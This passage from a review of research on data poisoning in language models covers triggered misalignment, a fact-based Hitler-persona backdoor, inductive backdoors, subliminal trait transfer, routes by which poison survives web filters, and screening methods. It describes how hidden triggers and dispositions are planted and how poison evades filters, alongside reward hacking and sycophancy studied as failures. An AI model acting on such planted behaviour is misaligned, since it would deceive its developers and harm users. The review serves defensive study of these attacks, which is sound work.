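Clean data can make the conditional behaviour stronger. Clarke and colleagues showed this for a harmless persona in their bird-name experiment, and also tested it with reward hacking. In their bad examples, a system prompt asked the assistant to do whatever would satisfy the grader. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, to prevent emergent misalignment, because they give the model an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. After Qwen3-8B was trained on 970 of these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated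 questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model, so the bad examples alone would have seemed nearly harmless. When Clarke and colleagues replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal system prompt was 4.5%. When they used mathematics problems as the clean data instead, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 6.0%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because they are the highest rates each model reached during training.

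### Hidden behaviour without any clean data

A model can learn when to misbehave without any good examples in its fine-tuning dataset. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters solely on 1,247 examples of harmful medical advice, all with the same formatting instruction in the prompt. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of test questions with that instruction and at most 1.0% without it. Adding clean medical examples to the training data made almost no difference to either figure.

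The instruction didn't have to match exactly. When Saxena reworded it, one model's misalignment rate dropped from 21.8% to about 10% or 11%, still far above the rate without the instruction. A user could therefore activate a poisoner's trigger by accident by writing something similar, which makes the planted behaviour more dangerous but also easier to discover.

The separation was weaker for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the three models gave misaligned answers to between 6% and 16% of questions that lacked the instruction. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every kind of prompt, and that adding a trigger and ordinary instruction data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. Clean data is therefore important for hiding misalignment in some cases but unnecessary in others. Saxena's models had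 already been trained on many good answers without the instruction during ordinary post-training, which may have provided the same contrast as clean data.

A user's way of writing could also serve as the cue. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with stereotyped answers and added 4 to 200 such pairs to a fine-tuning set of about 4,000 or 15,000 examples. With 200 pairs in the larger set, the toxicity score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.6 to 66.1 for prompts in that dialect, and from 0.3 to 7.4 for standard English. But in the 3-billion-parameter model, the score for the dialect fell from 5.3 without poison to 2.4 with the same 200 pairs. We can't infer from such erratic results how much poison it takes to bias a model against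 a group.

### Harmless facts that add up to a person

A careful reviewer could have noticed something wrong with all the bad examples so far. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which used training data that contained nothing objectionable. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Clarke and colleagues note that the effect was strong in GPT-4.1 but much weaker in open models.

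In a more dangerous version, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers about personal matters, such as taste in music. Each answer was true of Adolf Hitler but harmless, and did not identify him on its own. None of the data expressed a political opinion. After training on it, the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. The model had linked the combined details to Hitler and drawn the rest of the persona from what it had learned in pretraining.

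Dubiński and colleagues describe a version with a trigger in more detail. The 90 examples shared a formatting instruction, and Betley and colleagues mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples written by the model itself, so the poison rate was about 2.9%. After this training, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When the prompt contained the formatting instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers, and 11% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. The ordinary data again hid the persona, since Clarke and colleagues report that training on the 90 examples alone produced it even without the trigger.

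This is the clearest case of training on facts changing a model's disposition. All 90 answers would pass both a fact-check and a filter for harmful content. The change also took far fewer poisoned examples than the 1,500 that produced broad misalignment through health advice, probably because the facts all pointed to one well-documented person and the ordinary data did not contradict them. If so, the method should work poorly for someone who appears rarely in the model's pretraining data.

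An inoculation prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with a system prompt that gave the model a reason to play an unexpected character. In nine of ten training runs, the persona was largely suppressed when they tested the model without a system prompt. When they restored the training prompt, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. Some similarly worded prompts also brought the persona back, including an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under system prompts very close to it. The outcome therefore seems to depend on details that a developer could not easily predict.

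Betley and colleagues also showed that neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the machine protects people. When they told the model that it was the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model inferred both the trigger and the response from its general knowledge. A reviewer searching the dataset would have found only examples of good behaviour.

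## Traits carried by data that never mentions them

The 90 facts about Hitler were harmless, but someone who read them together could have worked out whom they described. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. This could help a poisoner, because people who read the data would not be able to tell what a model would learn from it. But the effect usually occurs only when the model that generated the data and the model trained on it are closely related, and most experiments have used only data that carries the trait.

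### Number lists from a biased teacher

In the standard experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student is a copy of the same model without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. In one of the strongest results, a Qwen student trained on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher named the cat 87% of the time (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*).

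*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study, by Cloud and colleagues, found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in an open Qwen model. The original study also found that students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's filtered output, which contained nothing like the insecure code or bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. Traits passed through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

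Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the researchers' filters might have missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

The failure of transfer between different models is stronger evidence against leftover meaning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell almost to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. If the numbers had carried an association people would recognise, such as cats and nine lives, Qwen should have been able to learn it too. With a variant of the method, Draganov and colleagues found that traits did cross between model families, and that no data filter they tested reliably removed them. The strength of the traits depended on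 the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. Hickok's suspicion may be partly right for this variant, because Feng and colleagues report that people and models can often find subtle traces of the preference in its data.

### The student's training matters as much as the data

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can use to change each parameter matrix. The student that named the cat 87% of the time was trained with a rank of 1, the lowest possible. When Feng and colleagues instead trained all of the parameters on the same number of sequences, the student named the cat 3% of the time.

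Subliminal learning is not an artefact of LoRA, although a similar pattern had led Nief and colleagues to conclude that it was. With 500,000 different sequences, students acquired the preference strongly at every rank tested, and so did fully fine-tuned ones. Repeating sequences strengthened the preference less than adding new ones did. After 40 passes through 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students still showed less preference than students that had seen 25,800 sequences twice.

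Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many free parameters and little data can memorise the sequences. A student with fewer free parameters, or more sequences, has to learn the general pattern behind them, and adopting the teacher's bias may be the simplest way to do that. Their figures are close to a best case for transfer, since they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait in each setting.

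The effect can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under three system prompts, then tested each student under all three. The table shows how often students with rank-8 additions named the wolf. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
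|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| No system prompt | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In each column, the student performs best when the test prompt matches its training prompt. The student trained as "ChatGPT" named the wolf almost every time under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's. The system prompt had accidentally become a trigger, as the code format did in the experiments on conditional misalignment. A developer who deploys a model with a different prompt from the one used in training might therefore see little sign of a preference the model acquired.

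### A small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues supported their experiments with a theorem. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), it shows that one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The theorem applies only if the two models started from the same parameters.

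A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the student has the original parameters and that the teacher's differ from them by a small change Δ, which gave it the trait. If the student trains to match the teacher's output probabilities on some set of prompts, its first step is approximately

$$\delta \approx \eta F \Delta$$

where η is the learning rate. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much a change in each direction of parameter space alters the model's outputs on those prompts. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

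$$\Delta^\top \delta \approx \eta\, \Delta^\top F \Delta \geq 0$$

because a Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The step can't point away from the teacher, and the overlap is zero only if Δ makes no difference to the outputs on those prompts. The subject of the prompts doesn't enter into it. In an unrelated model, the same parameters do different jobs, so Δ has no particular meaning there and the argument breaks down. That fits the failure to transfer from GPT-4o to Qwen.

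But the theorem covers only one small training step, so it doesn't establish how far the student moves in a full training run or whether its behaviour changes noticeably. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's parameters. In the standard experiment, the trait is in a system prompt and the teacher's parameters are identical to the student's, so Δ is zero. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) notes that the theorem applies more directly to teachers that acquired the trait through fine-tuning, which also pass it on.

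Similar algebra helps explain why the students need so many examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher its trait by adding a known vector to its internal activity, then measured how closely a student recovered that vector from number lists. A few hundred sequences were enough for an almost exact match when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but it fell well short even with tens of thousands when it was trained only on the tokens the teacher wrote.

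A written token is a noisy record of the probabilities behind it, and text on the web contains only the tokens. Some parts of the vector hardly affect the numbers, so the student must train for a long time to recover them, and the same training amplifies the noise. Only fresh samples average the noise out. Chen and colleagues found that new answers to old prompts worked as well as new prompts, which suggests the difficulty is noise rather than a lack of variety.

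### Weak correlations that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain the effect without referring to a model's parameters. They start from an observed regularity in the probabilities that language models give to responses:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

Here s is the system prompt, p the user's prompt and r the response, while φ and ψ turn text into vectors of roughly 10,000 numbers. Adding a system prompt that asks for a trait then changes the log-probability of a response by about

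$$v \cdot \psi(p, r), \qquad v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$$

where ∅ stands for an empty system prompt. The vector v is the direction of the trait. Any training example for which the product is positive pushes the model slightly in that direction, even if the example is a list of numbers. A teacher's answers tend to have positive products because the teacher wrote them under the system prompt, which made them more likely.

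Suppose all these vectors have length 1. In 10,000 dimensions, an unrelated example will typically have a product of around 0.01, positive or negative. The products of 10,000 random examples would mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1 in either direction. If all of them were positive, the total would be about 80. No single example would look suspicious in either case.

This account led to the prediction that a behaviour can be taught without generating any new data. An ordinary preference dataset should already contain many pairs that lean slightly towards almost any behaviour, and training on a subset of those pairs should be enough to teach it. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected such subsets from real datasets. Models trained on them acquired preferences for particular animals, took on an evil persona, or replied in a language absent from the selected data. Syla and Li (2026), in notes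 on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, add that the researchers had removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. The subsets also worked on models other than the one used to select them.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts repeated this with more worrying traits. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for either sycophancy or misalignment. They then trained five models, four of them unrelated to the selecting model, and each showed more of the chosen trait than it did after training on a random subset. But the method depends on the dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduced the effect on the same collection of pairs, but the selection raised sycophancy by less than 3% on a preference dataset released with Olmo 3.

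A poisoner could use selection alone, without writing or altering any pairs. Every pair is genuine and has its original label, so checking the labels would turn up no errors. However, the attacker would have to control which pairs the developer keeps, and in these experiments the selected pairs were the student's entire training set.

The log-linear account assumes that ψ is roughly the same in every model. That explains why the preference subsets work across models, but makes it harder to explain why number lists mostly don't. The account also doesn't explain why the rank of a LoRA adapter should matter so much.

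### A direction that the student copies

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait in the models' internal activity. They averaged the changes that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activity to get a steering vector, a direction that can be used to steer a model towards the trait. They found that fine-tuning had shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction.

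To check whether this direction caused the effect, they removed it from the teacher's activity while the teacher wrote its numbers, leaving the system prompt in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead removed the system prompt and added the direction, students acquired the preference. In trained students, undoing the shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the preference. The direction therefore explains much, but not all, of the effect.

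This may explain how numbers can carry a meaning. Adding a steering vector to a model changes what it says about cats, but also disturbs unrelated outputs in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering the data removes everything about cats and leaves the disturbances. The student can best reproduce these by learning the vector, and its opinion of cats changes as a side effect. Blank and colleagues found that students even learned random vectors, which had no meaning to pass on. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found further evidence that the signal depends on a model's peculiarities. Adding random noise to the weights of the teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model.

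The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that Blank and colleagues could produce in Qwen by steering were mostly the ones that students acquired (a correlation of 0.75). Neither steering nor the number lists had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. The vectors did not help between models. A vector from an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

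That explains why number lists fail to transfer between model families, but not why the preference subsets succeed. Perhaps preference pairs written in ordinary language contain associations that all models share, while numbers mostly reflect one model's quirks. Blank and colleagues also thought the effect required low-rank training and an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Feng and colleagues have since produced it without either, given enough data.

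Training data can carry a trait even when students fail to acquire it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts took number lists that had hardly changed Llama students and recovered from them system prompts naming the teacher's preferred animal. The Llama students did acquire the preference when only their embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, were trained.

All three accounts describe a small push in a consistent direction that adds up over many examples. Each locates that direction in a different place (the model's parameters, probabilities or activity), but all three may describe the same process. None yet predicts how strongly a given dataset will change a given student.

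### What happens when most of the data are clean

Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested dilution by replacing varying shares of the biased number lists with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased copy of the teacher, keeping each training set at 10,000 lists. The student's preference generally grew with the biased share. Because the total never changed, the test can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number of biased lists. But in the variant Draganov and colleagues studied, the effect depended on the share, unlike in the backdoor experiments, where it depended mainly on the count.

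The equations used by Chen and colleagues suggest why, although they did not test mixtures. Suppose that a share q of the examples comes from a teacher whose trait is the vector Δ, and the rest comes from the same model without the trait, answering the same kind of prompts. If the student has so far learned a vector x, the average push on it is approximately

$$qF(\Delta - x) + (1-q)F(0 - x) = F(q\Delta - x)$$

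The student's shift, x, stops growing at x = qΔ, where q is the biased fraction of the data and Δ is the teacher's shift. With 1% biased data, the student would acquire only a hundredth of the teacher's shift. More examples would reduce the noise but not change this limit. Clean text does little to weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger, but here every ordinary answer from an unbiased copy of the model pulls the student away from the trait.

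This calculation is simplified and applies to small changes, and clean data from other sources might dilute the trait less. The content of that data may not matter much. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model's preference passed to student models through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text opposed the preference. Text that criticises cats may therefore do less to cancel a hidden preference for cats than neutral text written by a model without that preference.

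No experiment described here mixed a few hundred trait-carrying documents into a pretraining corpus. The results so far make it unlikely that so few documents could shift a model's disposition this way. An outsider would also need a teacher model closely related to the target, or a kind of data that works across model families.

### When models write each other's training data

Accidental spread is more plausible than deliberate poisoning because a developer may use one model to generate all the data for a training stage. Close to 100% of that data is then affected, without an attacker having to insert any. The risk is greatest when the model that writes the data and the model trained on it come from the same base model, as when a company fine-tunes one version and uses it to write examples for another. If the first version has an undetected flaw that can be passed on, removing its visibly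 bad answers may not keep the flaw out of the second.

Olmo 3 is less worrying in this respect because the outside models that wrote many of its training answers do not share its starting parameters. Traits that a reader could recognise in those answers could still spread in the ordinary way, and the findings on preference subsets suggest some less visible ones might too. The same findings raise a question about models that choose training data rather than write it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts deliberately selected the pairs that leaned most strongly towards a trait, so their results don't show how much an ordinary quality filter with a slight bias would pass on.

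A developer who tests a student model only for the teacher's exact trait can miss a change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquired related traits, such as a preference for a different colour. Most of the evidence concerns simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues regard the transfer of more complex behaviour as an open question. A small trial run can also miss an inherited trait, since full fine-tuning passed on the preference for cats only when the student saw far more sequences.

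## How much poison enters a training set and what screening finds

In the experiments so far, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An outside attacker has to publish it online, where a crawler has to collect it. It then has to survive text extraction and the developer's filters. Most attempts would probably fail, but some would get through because ordinary filters are designed to remove poor writing rather than poison.

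### Wikipedia as an early test case

Developers usually train on periodic copies of Wikipedia instead of the live site. Volunteers reverse most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the copy is made stays in that copy. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates from 18 months of edit histories that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. The researchers made no edits themselves.

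That figure is the average chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the copy, so an attacker would have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that edit limits and IP blocks would probably prevent this. Poisoning 250 articles is more plausible, since it would take about 3,800 edits at the same success rate.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of the original OLMo training data, 4.3%, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to about 0.27% of that corpus, well above the 0.1% they tested. Newer corpora rely less on Wikipedia. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used for Olmo 3, according to Graf and colleagues, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%.

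Models for other languages may be more exposed, because their training data often rely more on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

Wikipedia's editors can correct a copy of the site before its release. Carlini and colleagues calculated that waiting a day for corrections, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl has no such editors and no trusted earlier version to compare a page with.

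### From a web comment to a training document

Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison could enter through comment sections. They edited archived pages from Common Crawl rather than posting on real websites, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
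|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

Overall, about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the training set. The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but apparently not because of the poison, since they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The filters judge whole pages, so a short comment probably has little influence on the result. Having GPT-4.1 reword the comments over several rounds did not significantly increase the share of pages that passed.

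Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, but this includes pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. On pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments survived, so an attacker would need to plant roughly 6,300 to get 250 through. However, in a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account, and archived pages don't show what other spam protection a site has.

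The comparison with the 250-document backdoor also favors the attacker, because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to supply as much text.

Shifting a product preference would probably take more. The lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues tried, 0.001%, came to about 520,000 tokens for their largest model, or some 10,000 comments. If the effect on such preferences depends on the rate of poison rather than the amount, an attacker would need about 1.2 million surviving comments among Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens.

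Online advertisements were not a usable route for poisoned text. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page. Even when they loaded pages in a browser, they found no advertiser's text in the part a crawler would extract.

### Rewriting removes triggers but keeps opinions

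Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting by GPT-4o mini affects the four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had used.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger | Trigger and nonsense | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
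| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Favouring one product or company | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against unusual triggers but poorly against opinions. Other common filters have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues expect a filter for unpredictable text might catch the nonsense and a toxicity filter might catch some of the harmful answers. But neither filter would have anything to detect in a fluent comparison of two printer brands.

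### Datasets and models from other people

If a developer downloads a public post-training dataset and uses all of it, every poisoned example enters the training set without having to be picked up by a web crawl. Developers also download checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, and continue training from there. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that attackers can use either poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints to make coding agents run malicious code. With a poisoned checkpoint, the developer may have no training data to screen, because the poison is already in the parameters.

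A publisher can protect a dataset against later tampering by releasing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This matters most for datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. Carlini and colleagues found that for less than $60 a year, someone could buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the large datasets they studied. They checked two of those datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none. The publishers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers' warning.

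But hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Hashes don't protect against a dishonest publisher either, since they only confirm that the user received what the publisher released.

### A good filter and a rare poison

Suppose that a pretraining corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of clean ones. It will flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. In general, the poisoned share of the flagged documents is

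$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the poison rate, r is the share of poison that the filter catches, and f is the share of clean documents that it flags. When π is much smaller than f, nearly everything flagged is clean. The same filter would do far better on smaller datasets. The last two rows below use the sizes of Olmo 3's SFT and preference data.

| Training set | Poisoned items | Clean items flagged | Poisoned items flagged | Poisoned share of flagged items |
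|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion documents | 250 | 1,000,000 | 248 | 0.02% |
| 2.3 million SFT examples | 250 | 2,300 | 248 | 10% |
| 200,000 preference pairs | 1,000 | 199 | 990 | 83% |

Checking the million flagged documents by hand, at one minute each, would take almost 17,000 hours. The developer could instead delete them all, which would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave only two or three poisoned documents. An attacker would then have to get 25,000 documents as far as the filter for 250 to pass. The low base rate therefore makes it hard to find out whether anyone attacked, but the developer can still remove most of the poison.

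The 99% rate is the doubtful assumption, because a developer can measure it only on known kinds of poison and an attacker may use another kind. Deletion can also have side effects if the flagged documents have something in common. A filter that removed suspicious praise of one company would also remove much of the sincere praise, and might bias the model against the company. For preference data, developers can also use the robust versions of DPO, which limit the damage from flipped labels without identifying them.

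### Why dispositions are harder to screen for

A fact-checker can't settle whether one car is more comfortable than another, and the web is full of sincere comments on such questions. If anything reveals the poison, it is a pattern across many documents.

In the earlier example, 250 poisoned documents favour one product and 1,000 clean ones compare it fairly with another. If the clean ones are evenly split, the favoured product wins 750 of 1,250 comparisons, or 60%. That is about seven standard deviations from an even split, so chance would almost never produce it if people had no preference. But the developer doesn't know what the split should be, because customers may prefer that product. The developer would also have to think of checking these two products among all the other subjects in the training data.

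The pattern is even harder to spot in the 90 harmless facts that gave a model Hitler's persona, and readers can't see it at all in number lists from a biased teacher model. Developers can avoid judging each example by removing a whole subject, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI, but only if they know which subject to remove.

### Acceptable examples that cause harm elsewhere

An example can also be appropriate in its own setting but still teach a model to do harm in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 such examples at a time. In one dataset, the assistant recommended choosing farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. The models trained on it also tended to favour one sex when answering questions about people.

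A language model wrote the examples, and the researchers removed the few that a judge model rated as misaligned, generally under 1%. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex | Equal treatment of women and men | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data and code | Handling people's private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
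| Describing dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

General tests would have missed most of this, because no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the usual questions for emergent misalignment. The internal changes also differed from those in emergent misalignment. Bakman and colleagues found almost no relation between the directions associated with misalignment in the three experiments, and so no sign of a shared malicious persona.

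The test questions were close to a worst case, because the language model wrote each one to match a training example, with similar wording and a setting in which the same behaviour would be wrong. When Bakman and colleagues had the privacy questions reworded, the models gave fewer misaligned answers, though still clearly more than before training. To see whether ordinary data could also cause misaligned answers, they picked 391 examples that resembled the test from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. In these examples, which nobody had designed to cause harm, the assistant chose between options such as types of vehicle. Training on them made models less fair when choosing between groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

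Mixing in good data helped only when it covered the affected subject. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the number of original training examples, did not reliably reduce the privacy problem. As few as 50 good examples about private data brought it back to its level before training. This fits the earlier evidence that later training removes what it contradicts, but to use this fix, a developer would have to know which subject was at risk. Bakman and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict a model's behavior by inspecting its training data alone.

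### Predicting the effect before training

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well such predictions can work. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Before training, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure in a given model.

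Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROC scores from 0.48 to 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the task. An AI agent searched the dataset for harmful patterns, and a second step rated how strongly those patterns pushed towards the failure in question and towards any failure. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with the failure's frequency in earlier training runs and the target model's failure rate before training. On unseen datasets and stronger models, the system reached an AUROC of 0.801. Its accuracy was 69.7% on a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures.

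In the original test set, about 22% of cases were failures. If the system were equally accurate on failures and non-failures, about 39% of its warnings would be correct. Its warnings could help a developer decide which datasets to examine first, but they are too unreliable to be the only basis for accepting or rejecting a dataset.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to find and remove suspicious examples from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. On multiple-choice tests, all four models tested showed their smallest increase in misalignment, or tied for it, when trained on the remaining data. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In an audit of GPT-4.1's behaviour in longer conversations, the increase was 0.09 with this filter and 0.13 with no filter, and the error bars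 overlapped.

All these datasets had about 1,000 examples, and when the researchers mixed bad examples into real conversations, the bad ones made up at least 10% of the data. The agent typically read 100 to 200 examples. A random sample of 200 from a billion documents would have a one in 20,000 chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones. The agent can also search for suspicious text, but it would need some idea of what to search for.

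### Tracing a change back to its examples

If a developer has already found a bad behaviour, it can try to work out which training examples caused it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* does this with influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$I_m = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_m$$

Here φ measures the behaviour and ℓ_m is the model's loss on example m. Giving the example more weight moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ_m, where H describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Multiplying this by the gradient of φ gives the effect on the behaviour. Calculating H exactly would take far too much compute for a language model, so the researchers approximated it. A method that needs less compute, and only measures how closely the gradients of φ and ℓ_m align, worked nearly as well.

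*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* checked its influence scores by removing examples and retraining. A model trained on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores lowered this rate by 5 points. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference, and removing the fifth that WildGuard, an ordinary harmfulness classifier, rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate either. The influence scores therefore contain information that a harmfulness rating misses. But even without the highest-scoring examples, the remaining four-fifths still made the model badly misaligned.

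The WildGuard classifier was better than influence scores at finding bad advice among good. In a dataset with equal amounts of each, it separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. It also takes less compute, so it is a good first choice for developers screening for openly harmful advice. Influence scores might be more useful when the examples look harmless, but this study did not test such data.

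The scores also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. A developer therefore can't rely on a small model to identify the examples that matter most for a large one. Checking the scores also took a lot of computation, because each filtering experiment involved training 12 models.

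### What researchers have tried at pretraining scale

The experiments on context confusion, forecasting and influence all used supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred to a few thousand examples. Chen and colleagues leave pretraining to future work, and suggest that forecasts from an early checkpoint could let developers stop a bad run before it finishes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites a 2025 paper by Chang and colleagues that already applies the general method to pretraining, tracing influence and facts. But calculating a gradient for every document takes roughly as much computation as training on them all once. Finding a few hundred documents that changed a model's disposition would also be harder than finding the sources of a fact.

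Graf and colleagues tested filters that developers use on pretraining data, but those filters were not designed to find poison. Neither was the filter for text about AI that Tice and colleagues used in pretraining. The harmless test markers that Zhang and colleagues proposed could test screening directly if some of them only expressed a preference and the screeners had no hint of the subject.

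## Finding a changed disposition in a trained model

A developer who suspects that poisoned data got past the filters can still test the finished model. A company that downloads someone else's model often has no other option. Testers can fairly easily find a behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversation, but they are much less likely to find one that depends on a trigger. Even access to the model's parameters helps only with some kinds of trigger.

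### How many answers a test needs

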